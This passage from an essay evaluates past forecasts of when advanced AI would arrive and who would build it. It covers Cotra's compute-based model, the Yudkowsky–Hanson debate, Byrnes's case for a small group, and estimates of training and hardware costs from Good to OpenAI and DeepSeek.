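Starting from 2020, the slower rate gives about 2042 and the faster one about 2032. This calculation greatly simplifies the models, which use growth rates that change over time and a range of requirements instead of one. For example, spending can't keep multiplying forever, which is one reason Cotra's median was about ten years later than this calculation gives. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's full model, he got 2030.

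The simple version still helps show how much each error mattered. The old inputs imply physical compute growth of about 2.8-fold a year (3.6 divided by 1.3).

| Inputs | Physical compute, yearly growth | Gain from algorithms, yearly | Years to cross twelve factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 21.6 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8-fold | 3-fold | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 11.7 |

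Correcting the algorithms alone removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years, so Alexander is right that this one correction would have brought the model very close to the later result.

Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on this input. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 researchers could do it with a forty-fourth of the original compute, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months. An older study of six other areas of computing suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

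A halving time of 16 months is a gain of about 70% a year, so Cotra had lowered the paper's rate by more than half. She reasoned, sensibly, that researchers could work directly on image recognition because they had a clear test for it, while nobody had a test for transformative AI, which might also need progress on several separate problems. But leaving the rate at 70% would have shortened the wait only to about 18 years, so most of the error came from the paper's choice of task, matching AlexNet, which had become easy. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve about ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements.

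For the same reason, the 200% figure is very uncertain. It describes recent frontier models, and nobody knows whether it applies to whatever is still missing for transformative AI. If algorithms improve that part by only 70% a year, crossing the twelve factors of ten takes about 15 years, even if physical compute grows at the rate Epoch AI gives. The rate of algorithmic improvement is also hard to measure, because companies rarely train old designs at modern scale to see how much compute they would need.

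### The objections

Yudkowsky thought the anchors were irrelevant. How much compute evolution used depends on how evolution works, and he saw no reason why an engineered mind should need a similar amount. He also expected discoveries that a smooth rate of "algorithmic progress" couldn't represent. For example, having 30% more of any resource would not have let an engineer build an aeroplane in 1900, but an engineer could build one in 1920.

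Alexander replies that no such discovery had arrived by 2026. Models had kept improving with effective compute, much as Cotra assumed. The closest thing to a break in this trend came in 2024, when developers began letting models compute for much longer before answering (test-time compute). He thinks this change was too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

Critics answered in 2026 that test-time compute was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each new generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the last, but GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. If GPT-5 was still a large improvement, much of the gain must have come from something Cotra's model did not track. The critics have a point, but the gain may be hard to repeat, because a model that computes for long enough can cost more than a person would. The gain also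 came from using more compute, so it is not much like the invention of the aeroplane.

Yudkowsky had a second argument that doesn't depend on the anchors. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would have decades to find better ones, and probably would. Both possibilities, early success with existing methods or their replacement by better ones, therefore pointed to a date before 2050. The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't give a specific date. Someone could also have made the same argument in 1970, and the wait turned out to be long.

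The anchors themselves are harder to defend. Nearly all the compute in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms. Alexander says this hardly matters, because the high and low anchors cancel out, and keeping only the anchor based on a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The critics reply that an average of absurd numbers can look reasonable by luck. Multiplying five independent guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, typically gives a combined error of less than fivefold, but that doesn't help if one of the guesses has nothing to do with the answer.

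Alexander also understates how much the choice of horizon matters. The short and long horizons differ by a factor of a million, or about 11 years at 3.6-fold annual growth. That is as large as the effect of the wrong growth rate.

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader, raised a more technical objection in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that AI would be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, but the model treats the result as a fact about the algorithms of 2020 and counts improvements from that year. Had she started from 2000, her own improvement rate of 30% a year would have made algorithms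 190 times better by 2020, changing the answer by that factor. This is a serious problem, and Alexander asked whether everyone had missed it.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model rested on one assumption, that computers would keep getting cheaper at the rate called Moore's law. If they did so for long enough, there would eventually be enough compute for anything, including a rerun of evolution. He was probably wrong about which assumption mattered most. But he also noticed that Cotra had little support for her rate of algorithmic progress, and that rate turned out to determine the result. A reader of her report could therefore have found this weakness years before there was data to show it.

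Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident. Cotra had treated the requirement as uncertain but used single values for the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress. If she had instead given equal weight to growth of 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold, even the simple version would have given a 50% chance of arrival by around 2032. Her actual forecast gave less than a 10% chance of arrival by the date typically forecast in early 2026. Hobbhahn also predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, though he had two more years of data.

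### Whether a corrected model deserves credit

Cotra deserves credit for predicting in 2020 that companies would multiply their spending on training for years, and that neural networks would keep improving as spending grew. Both were far from obvious at the time. Her forecasts have now been tested against several years of data, and opinion polls from the time were less accurate on spending.

The corrected date of 2030 deserves much less credit, because nobody produced it in 2020 and it can't be checked yet. Alexander treats its agreement with what informed people now expect as a point in its favour. That agreement can't show that computing power predicts better than opinion, because it uses opinion as the test.

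Cotra's original date does not support this view either. In 2019 the researchers in Zhang's survey put HLMI at 2060, and the forecast on a Metaculus question about general AI moved from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3. Her median in the early 2050s was a little earlier than the researchers' date and about twenty years later than the revised Metaculus forecast. The three definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that her model added information that the opinion forecasts lacked.

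The model's many adjustable inputs are a further problem. Some critics suspect that Cotra would have changed another input, perhaps without noticing, if the answer had come out shockingly early. When she moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, she made several changes to the model, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. That doesn't show bias, and in 2020 she had found only one study that measured progress on modern neural networks in the form she needed. But with so many inputs, someone with hindsight can usually find one to correct.

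The model's most important input, the amount of compute required for transformative AI, has barely been tested. Only the lifetime anchor has clearly failed, because developers have trained models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and none has transformed the world. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will pass the short-horizon anchor around 2027, the medium one around 2030, the long one around 2033 and the evolution anchor around 2037. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, correcting the growth rate will not be enough to fix the model.

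## The prediction that a small group would build it

Many people in AI have believed that advanced AI is held back mainly by a lack of understanding, whereas forecasts based on computing power assume it is held back mainly by hardware. These people think intelligence rests on a few insights, and that anyone who had them would need only a modest amount of programming and a modest computer. On this view, money and staff help little, because a thousand ordinary researchers may never have an idea that one exceptional researcher has quickly. A handful of able people could therefore build advanced AI before any government or large company.

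The human brain makes this prediction more plausible than it sounds, because human intelligence apparently needs neither much power nor a very long program. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and the genome, which contains the instructions for growing the brain and the rest of the body, holds less than a gigabyte of data.

### From ten men to 0.3 Manhattan Projects

The field's founders, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), suggested in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* that ten men study the subject for two months. They accepted that the computers of the day might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

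Their budget fits that belief. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500, or roughly $165,000 in today's money, to cover salaries, travel, rent, a secretary and some copying, but nothing for computer time. (The listed items add up to only $13,000, apparently because of an addition error.) According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy remembered asking for $15,000 and probably not spending all of the grant, though he said he had not looked at any documents.

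McCarthy and colleagues expected the summer to produce "a significant advance" on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves, rather than a complete thinking machine. One of the four, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, wrote in his own part of the proposal that he did not know "how many years or generations" it would take to program originality. The proposal therefore shows what the founders thought a good start would require, but much less about who they thought would finish the work.

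McCarthy later gave a much larger estimate of the resources AI would need. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him as saying in 1978 that AI needed 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and "the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects". Others quote a shorter version, with only the Einsteins and the Manhattan Project, and date it to 1977.

He was presumably joking about the decimals, but the combination requires fewer than nine great scientists, about the size of the Dartmouth group. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, so three-tenths of it is $600 million, more than 40,000 times the Dartmouth budget even before adjusting for inflation. By the late 1970s, then, McCarthy still expected a few people to have the ideas, but he no longer thought the whole job would be cheap.

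### The Singularity Institute and the debate with Hanson

The Singularity Institute (later MIRI) went further and planned to build the machine itself. In 2006 it said on its website that it was seeking money to create an AI that could improve its own design, which its co-founder Yudkowsky called a "seed AI". With this plan, a few people might do the work of thousands, because they would only have to write a first version that was good at programming. That version would write a better one, and so on.

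Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought this very unlikely. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and their writings on the subject up to 2013 fill about 700 pages. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and transform the economy, but they disagreed about whether one project could quickly get far ahead of everyone else.

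Yudkowsky often spoke of "a brain in a box in a basement". He thought about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from human level, and he expected better algorithms to matter much more than bigger computers. His rough guess was that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe one from 1996. The processor in a good 2008 desktop did about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP a second. Carlsmith later estimated the brain's computation at around 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so Yudkowsky was assuming that a well-designed mind would need about 20,000 times less computation than the brain. He allowed that a large agency might build human-level AI first by using huge amounts of hardware.

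Hanson replied that useful tools seldom depend on a few great ideas alone. They also need "thousands of small insights", which accumulate among the many people who build and use them. He thought AI tended to succeed when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously.

They also disagreed about how easily improvements would spread, which matters a great deal for a small group. Suppose a team starts level with its rivals and makes its AI 10% better every month. If nobody else can use its discoveries, after two years its AI is nearly ten times as good as it was at the start. If rivals copy each discovery within two months, its lead never exceeds 21%. The AI systems of 2008 had little in common, so Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay with whoever made them. Hanson thought this variety was typical of a young technology, and he expected designs to converge, as they had for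 cars, and improvements to spread.

### Who was right

In 2023 a reader reviewed the whole debate and scored it. Neither man had attached probabilities or dates to most of his claims, so the reader could not calculate a Brier score and instead asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by events since the debate.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
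| Is Cyc, the hand-written store of knowledge, promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before emulations (computer copies of scanned brains)? | Yes | Probably not, but close | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one system help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter far more than compute? | Yes | No | Hanson |
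| Can AI largely do without accumulated human knowledge? | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Depends on the reading |

The reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better overall, though giving enough weight to Cyc might make it a draw. Hanson's advantage is larger on the size of the winning group. The questions about compute and about sharing improvements bear on group size most directly, and he did better on both. The emulation question is barely relevant, since either technology could come from a large project or a small one. Cyc is more relevant because writing it took a great many people. Its failure shows that Hanson could be wrong about which kind of collective effort would succeed, but it doesn't show that a small project would have worked.

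Other readers disputed several of the verdicts. The reviewer had argued that AI systems can share knowledge because people can merge two image-making networks by averaging their adjustable numbers. One reply was that this works only for networks that started from the same point, and that two language models trained separately can't readily share knowledge. Another was that companies mostly train new models from scratch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. These are good objections to the third verdict in the table but not to the fourth, because a better *method* can spread through a published paper or an employee who changes jobs, and an improvement to the transformer, the network design behind most language models, can also help with speech and images.

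A different reader defended Yudkowsky's emphasis on algorithms by arguing that modern papers would probably have helped the researchers of 2008 more than modern chips. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that a desktop would have been enough. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the fastest supercomputer of 2008, which did about 10¹⁵ a second, would have needed almost ten years to do that.

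Yudkowsky responded to the evidence on compute in a later discussion, where he attributed the heavy use of compute to "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than to a basic fact about computer science. Nothing that has happened so far can refute this, because a much cleverer method might exist that nobody has found. But he was also forecasting what people would do, which depends as much on the limitations of researchers as on the limits of computers.

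### Finding a method, training a model and running it

The best evidence for the small-group prediction comes from the discoveries behind modern AI. Three people at the University of Toronto built AlexNet in 2012 and trained it for about six days on two gaming graphics cards. Eight people at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 and trained the larger version in three and a half days on eight chips. A prediction in 2008 that teams this small would change the direction of the field would have been right.

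The numbers look very different for the large models that came afterwards.

| System | Year | People named | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 290 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | Over 3,000 | Not published |

The lists of names aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's list for GPT-4 includes lawyers and product managers, and many of the people on Google's list for Gemini 2.5 probably spent only part of their time on it. Still, the hundredfold increase in people between AlexNet and GPT-4 is too large to be just a change in how companies give credit. Compute grew about forty million-fold between the same two models.

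Much of the extra work has little to do with insight. Google's 2023 paper on its PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for the data, more than for the design of the network, and an even larger group for keeping the computers running. By 2017, OpenAI had decided that it would need far more money than it had planned.

"Building it" can therefore mean finding the method, training a leading system with it, or running the trained system. Three people did all of this for AlexNet. Eight people devised the transformer, but organisations with hundreds or thousands of staff have built the most capable systems that use it. Even the discoveries relied on other people's work. AlexNet needed a million photographs that tens of thousands of online workers had helped to label, and chips that the video game industry had paid to develop. Hanson could fairly cite this as support for his view.

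Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. One of Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out in 2023 that a language model could already run on a laptop, and suggested that thinking might need little computing power and only the search for the right program might need a lot. The reviewer replied that models small enough for a laptop were much less capable than the best ones and could not keep learning as a person does. Small models have improved a great deal since then, but somebody still has to train them, usually in a large data centre, and a group that can only run such a model did not build it.

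Some people who knew the field well still expected small teams to train leading systems. In a 2022 online discussion, one of them claimed that nine smart people could probably build a cutting-edge system within a year or two, since training one cost only around $10 million. He noted that small software teams quite often outperform teams of a thousand. Paul Christiano disagreed. He thought most of the difference between companies came from how much money they were willing to bet. He expected computing budgets and teams to keep growing over the following five years, and the gains from cleverness to keep shrinking.

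Christiano was right about budgets and teams, but probably too dismissive of cleverness, given how quickly algorithms have improved since. His opponent accepted OpenAI's long list of GPT-4 contributors, published ten months later, as evidence against his own view, but still expected small groups to stay within about a year of the leaders. He also suggested that a small team might use AI tools to outperform a large one, but companies sell those tools to anyone who pays, so large teams can use them too.

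### Byrnes's argument for a method nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, still expects a small group to build superintelligence. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, accepts that building language models takes giant companies, but he doesn't think language models will ever lead to superintelligence. He expects it to come from a method closer to the brain's that nobody has discovered yet.

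His main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm applied everywhere. Evolution had little time to change this design after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used the same design, without modification, to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which resembles a task on the African savannah. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" and that language models lack it and compensate with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

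Such a method could exist and still be undiscovered, despite the money at stake. Byrnes admits that profitable breakthroughs seldom go undiscovered for years, but it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and the proof may turn out to be short.

His compute estimates are unusually specific. He thinks one gaming graphics card could be enough to train a system to human level, and that the method will need a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²², which is a fiftieth of the lowest of Cotra's biological anchors. Training would still take more than six years on a fast gaming card running at 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so one card would be enough only if the method needed several times less compute than that. In practice, he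 expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks.

He also expects very little work to remain once the new method does anything impressive. He guesses that going from there to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years, the equivalent of at most six people working for five years, while *AI 2027* allows for millions of person-years. He expects this step to take at most two calendar years. Tens of thousands of groups around the world would then be able to train such a system. He tends to say that all this is probably 5 to 25 years away, but adds that nobody knows.

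This prediction is only about the last stage of the work. Byrnes himself says that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the brain's algorithm without success. Thousands of people may fail before one small group succeeds, and that group would build on what the others had learned.

The first reply to the essay raises the most serious objection. The commenter argues that a new method will probably work badly before it works well, and that people will run the early versions on the largest computers they have, perhaps combined with language models. More than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, the commenter expects somebody to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The owners of big data centres would then benefit first, even if a small group made the discovery.

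The commenter adds that advanced AI could take a long time to develop even if its core is simple. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but developing them took many years of research. Chess and Go programs also took years to pass through the range of human ability. Even for AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, the commenter estimates that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player took 30 to 300 times as much compute.

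Byrnes had tried to anticipate this objection. He says progress would be gradual only if something held it back after the method started to look impressive, and he can't see what that would be. The commenter suggests inefficiency. If the first working version needs a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, closing that gap could take years, during which the groups with the most chips would be ahead. This seems more likely than a method that is almost fully efficient when it first works, since AlexNet and the transformer both improved greatly after their discovery. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replies that those long improvements came mainly from the way language models depend on data and compute, and that a brain-like method would not need them, which nobody can check until such a method exists.

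Falling prices do help his case. Another reader estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps as much as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000, and expected the price to drop to around $30,000 within five years. Adjusted for inflation, $200,000 is close to what McCarthy and colleagues asked for in 1955. So a small group can now afford to test ideas at roughly the scale of a brain, which no group could do when Yudkowsky and Hanson argued.

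Most of Byrnes's forecast will be hard to check before it comes true, because he expects the new method to look like an obscure academic interest until shortly before it overtakes everything else. It is easier to test his claim that systems built on language models will never be able to found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

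## The prediction that only the richest organisations could build it

Byrnes expects advanced AI to come from a cheap method that nobody has found yet. Most people who expect it to come from larger neural networks have concluded instead that one of the few organisations able to spend billions of dollars will build the first system. They argue that even a rival who learns every good idea still has to pay for the computers.

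These forecasts are easier to check than most because many predict a specific price or winner. The price predictions have been more accurate than the predictions about who would win.

### Good's price

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), I. J. Good guessed that advanced AI would arrive in 1978. He estimated that it would cost 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion.

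American consumer prices have risen about elevenfold since then. The official index averaged 30.2 in 1962, according to the table *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U), 1960-2000*, and stood at 337.5 in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). In today's money, Good's central guess is therefore:

$500 million × 337.5 ÷ 30.2 ≈ $5.6 billion

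His range becomes roughly $560 million to $56 billion.

Good based his cost estimate on the brain. The cortex has about ten billion neurons, so he was allowing about five cents of 1962 money per neuron. He added that electronic parts would work about a million times faster than neurons, so his estimate might be too high. Either way, he thought the machine would be "cheap at the price".

He seems to have had countries in mind as the builders. He discussed what would happen if the first two machines were American and Russian, and hoped that there would eventually be only one, under United Nations control.

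His price estimate looks much more accurate today than his date, since companies now buy computers for AI at prices within his range. But we can't check the estimate because nobody has built the machine he described, and even a correct estimate would be weak evidence of foresight because the top of his range is a hundred times the bottom.

### What OpenAI's founders expected to need

OpenAI began in 2015 as a small non-profit laboratory, and its founders changed their minds about money within two years. The evidence comes from old emails and notes released since Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued the company in 2024. Each side has released material that helps its case.

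Each side has also accused the other of quoting selectively. In one court filing, Musk's lawyers quoted a 2017 remark to show that he wanted any new entity to remain philanthropic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) then printed more of the same notes, in which Musk was working out how OpenAI could move on from being a non-profit. The dates and sums in the emails are probably reliable, but the selection isn't neutral.

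The first plans for OpenAI were small. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He called the idea a Manhattan Project for AI, but a month later he proposed starting with seven to ten people in a spare building. Both emails are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

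That November the founders intended to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and suggested $1 billion. The pledge was chosen for its effect on the public, so it was not an estimate of what AGI would cost. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, together roughly a seventh of the pledge.

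Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, still held something close to the small-group view in February 2016, when he wrote that "powerful ideas are produced by top people" and that huge clusters of computers helped but mattered less. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, and *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes his explanation. He wrote that a large cluster used to let a company run many experiments at once but could not make a single big experiment run faster, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to link hundreds of chips to work on one experiment, which could be 100 times as big and take about the same time. He thought this had increased the size of the smallest cluster a serious competitor needed by 10 to 100 times.

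A month later he compared AI to particle physics and said that if the computers were too slow, "no amount of cleverness will result in AGI". OpenAI had 600 graphics chips (GPUs) and he wanted 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, had around 100,000. He also predicted that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

Some of Sutskever's other forecasts in this email did not come true. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and OpenAI to completely solve the problem of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) by the end of the following month.

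In March 2024, OpenAI wrote that its founders had realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars *per year*, but in December 2024 it wrote only that they would need billions for compute. The sums in the 2017 documents it quotes fit the second version better. Sutskever's $10 billion, which Musk warned would scare off donors, was a total. In notes from November 2017, Greg Brockman, another founder, estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018.

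On 26 December 2018, ten months after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering beside Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind. He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

Musk's 0% forecast can't be scored, because it assumed that OpenAI would make no dramatic change in how it worked and what it could spend. That condition didn't hold. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company that could take money from investors, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. If the forecast had been unconditional, a logarithmic score would have penalised it infinitely for giving 0% to something that happened.

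Musk's claim that OpenAI needed billions of dollars per year immediately was wrong about the timing. OpenAI produced GPT-3 in 2020 with $1 billion from Microsoft, which is a good deal less than billions every year. The amount was right about six years after he made the claim. Musk was also right that OpenAI needed a rich sponsor, although he had wanted the sponsor to be Tesla.

Three people have now estimated the total cost of building advanced AI, and their figures are surprisingly close. In today's money, Good's estimate was $5.6 billion, McCarthy's 0.3 Manhattan Projects come to about $11 billion, and Sutskever's $10 billion comes to about $14 billion. The last two conversions use the yearly figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*. The agreement probably isn't strong evidence about AI, because McCarthy was joking and all three may have been thinking of the largest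 project anyone had paid for.

### Three costs that people confuse

People who argue about what AI costs often mean different things. Some mean the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. Others mean everything a developer spends on compute in a year, including failed experiments. Still others mean the cost of buying the chips and constructing the buildings, which a developer may leave to a cloud company.

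*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful estimates of what a training run costs. It counts only electricity and the value the chips lose during the run. Chips lose about 28% of their value in a year as better ones come out. By this method, GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, while buying the hardware cost $800 million. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as those from this method.

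Using figures that OpenAI had shown investors, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, added two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public.

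The table keeps the three costs apart. The last column gives the forecasts that each cost can test.

| Cost | Example | Amount | Forecasts it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final training run | GPT-4, 2023 | $40 million | When a run would cost $1 billion |
| | Gemini Ultra, 2023 | $30 million | |
| | Grok 4, 2025 | $490 million | |
| A developer's R&D compute for one year | OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | Musk's "billions per year"; whether outsiders can compete |
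| | Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | |
| | MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | |
| Hardware and data centres | The machines that trained GPT-4 | $800 million | Good's $5.6 billion; Sutskever's $10 billion |
| | Stargate, a plan that OpenAI and partners announced in January 2025 | $500 billion over four years | |

Stargate's $500 billion is planned spending, and most of its computers would serve customers or train many different models. Comparing that figure with GPT-4's $40 million would make costs appear to have grown more than ten-thousandfold, mostly because it compares a building programme with a single training run.

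Insiders overestimated the cost of final training runs. In 2024 Dario Amodei expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, and up to $10 billion on one within the next two years. OpenAI spent roughly $500 million in total on the final runs for all the models that came out of about that year's work, including GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that the run for Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million, though the estimate relied on vague public statements by xAI.

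Cottier and colleagues were more cautious. They found that the cost of leading training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and calculated that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Costs now seem to be running behind that trend. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and finds that the record training cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, whereas growth of 2.4-fold a year would have raised it about eighteenfold. The true record may well be higher, since developers now publish little about their largest runs and Epoch AI can't estimate the cost of undisclosed ones.

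Still, a forecast too high by a factor of about two is a good one in this field. Cotra's model was also about right on spending, whereas the forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected even the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost far less than Grok 4 did.

The final training run has also become a poor guide to what a competitor needs. Cottier and colleagues assumed that all the compute behind a model came to between 1.2 and 4 times the compute for the final run. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on all this compute as on the final run. Pay and shares for researchers and engineers made up 29–49% of the total cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, while energy made up only 2–6%.

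Sutskever's $10 billion prediction belongs on the last line, and it has probably failed. The price of the hardware behind leading models was growing 2.5-fold a year. If it kept growing at that rate from GPT-4's $800 million, it passed $10 billion around the end of 2025, and on the usual view nobody had built AGI by then. Because he wrote "ultimately", he could still be right in a weaker sense if somebody one day builds AGI with cheaper hardware, but that wouldn't have helped OpenAI decide how much to raise.

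### Whether anyone could catch Google

In January 2018 Musk wrote to the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that without drastic action every company except Google would become irrelevant. His prediction was reasonable. Google had far more chips than anyone else, had invented the transformer, and owned DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go players.

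Musk's forecast was wrong about who would lead. In a June 2026 ranking reported in The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026), the top four models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Anthropic again and xAI, all ahead of Google's Gemini. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI, one of the best counterexamples to his own forecast, in 2023. The order changes every few months, and Google is still one of a handful of frontier developers, so the ranking doesn't show that Google's money and chips were useless.

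The three companies that overtook Google were also well funded. Microsoft paid for OpenAI's computers, Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Google invested in Anthropic too. Musk is the richest person in the world. He was right that a challenger would need money on Google's scale, but he seems to have assumed that only a company that already had it could compete. Investors turned out to be willing to provide that much money to a laboratory with a few hundred employees.

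The prediction has been right about the leading models since around 2020 if "only the richest organisations" means those that spend the most on AI, but it has been a poor guide if it means those that were richest beforehand. Apple and Amazon could both have outspent OpenAI in 2019, and neither had a model in that top four.

Governments are the richest organisations, but none is known to have trained a leading model. Good had pictured America and Russia in that role, and OpenAI's founders half expected something similar. In July 2017 Brockman set out a path in three stages: a non-profit until the end of the year, a company that did research and made hardware from 2018, and then "Government project (when: ??)". The first two predictions more or less came true, but the third can't be proved wrong because it has no date.

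### Outsiders and the price of DeepSeek

Altman made the best-known prediction that outsiders would fail. At an event in New Delhi in June 2023, an investor asked him how a small Indian team with about $10 million could build a serious foundation model (a large general model on which people build other products). Altman said it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI at this, but that such a team should try anyway.

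One month later, the owner of a Chinese hedge fund founded DeepSeek. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which did about as well on many tests as the best models OpenAI had released six months earlier. DeepSeek reported that training had taken about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Many people took this to mean that a team with $10 million could have done it after all.

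But the $5.6 million covers only the final run. DeepSeek's report stated that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning a cluster, since it values the hours of chip use at a rental price. The hedge fund had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before DeepSeek existed, and those alone would have cost far more than $10 million. Visual Capitalist's *Charted* gives the figure as $6 million and notes that it is disputed.

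Final training runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI and, according to accounts the Chinese companies later disclosed, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share fell in that range, a rough correction puts the cost of the compute behind V3 between $25 million and $58 million, excluding staff.

Altman's forecast has held for the team in the question, since no group is known to have reached the frontier on $10 million in total. It fails if he meant that nobody outside the handful of famous laboratories could come close, because DeepSeek did so within eighteen months on what was probably a small fraction of OpenAI's budget. The word "compete" is too vague to show which he meant. DeepSeek didn't take the lead, however, and the leaders kept using more computing power for training. The final run for Grok 4, about half a year later, took 246 million GPU-hours, nearly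 90 times as many as V3.

### The memo, and how far open models trail

A Google engineer made the opposite forecast in a leaked memo, which the newsletter SemiAnalysis published in May 2023. The engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over rivals, and thought hobbyists would overtake both companies. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model (its adjustable numbers) had leaked online two months earlier, and hobbyists were already improving it on ordinary computers for a few hundred dollars.

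Epoch AI's comparisons of open and closed models are the best test of this prediction. A model is open if its developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download and run it. The comparisons measure how long after the release of a leading closed model the first open model to match it is released. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated this lag at about a year, with a range of 5 to 22 months across different tests. A year later, using an index that combines many tests, it found an average lag of about three months.

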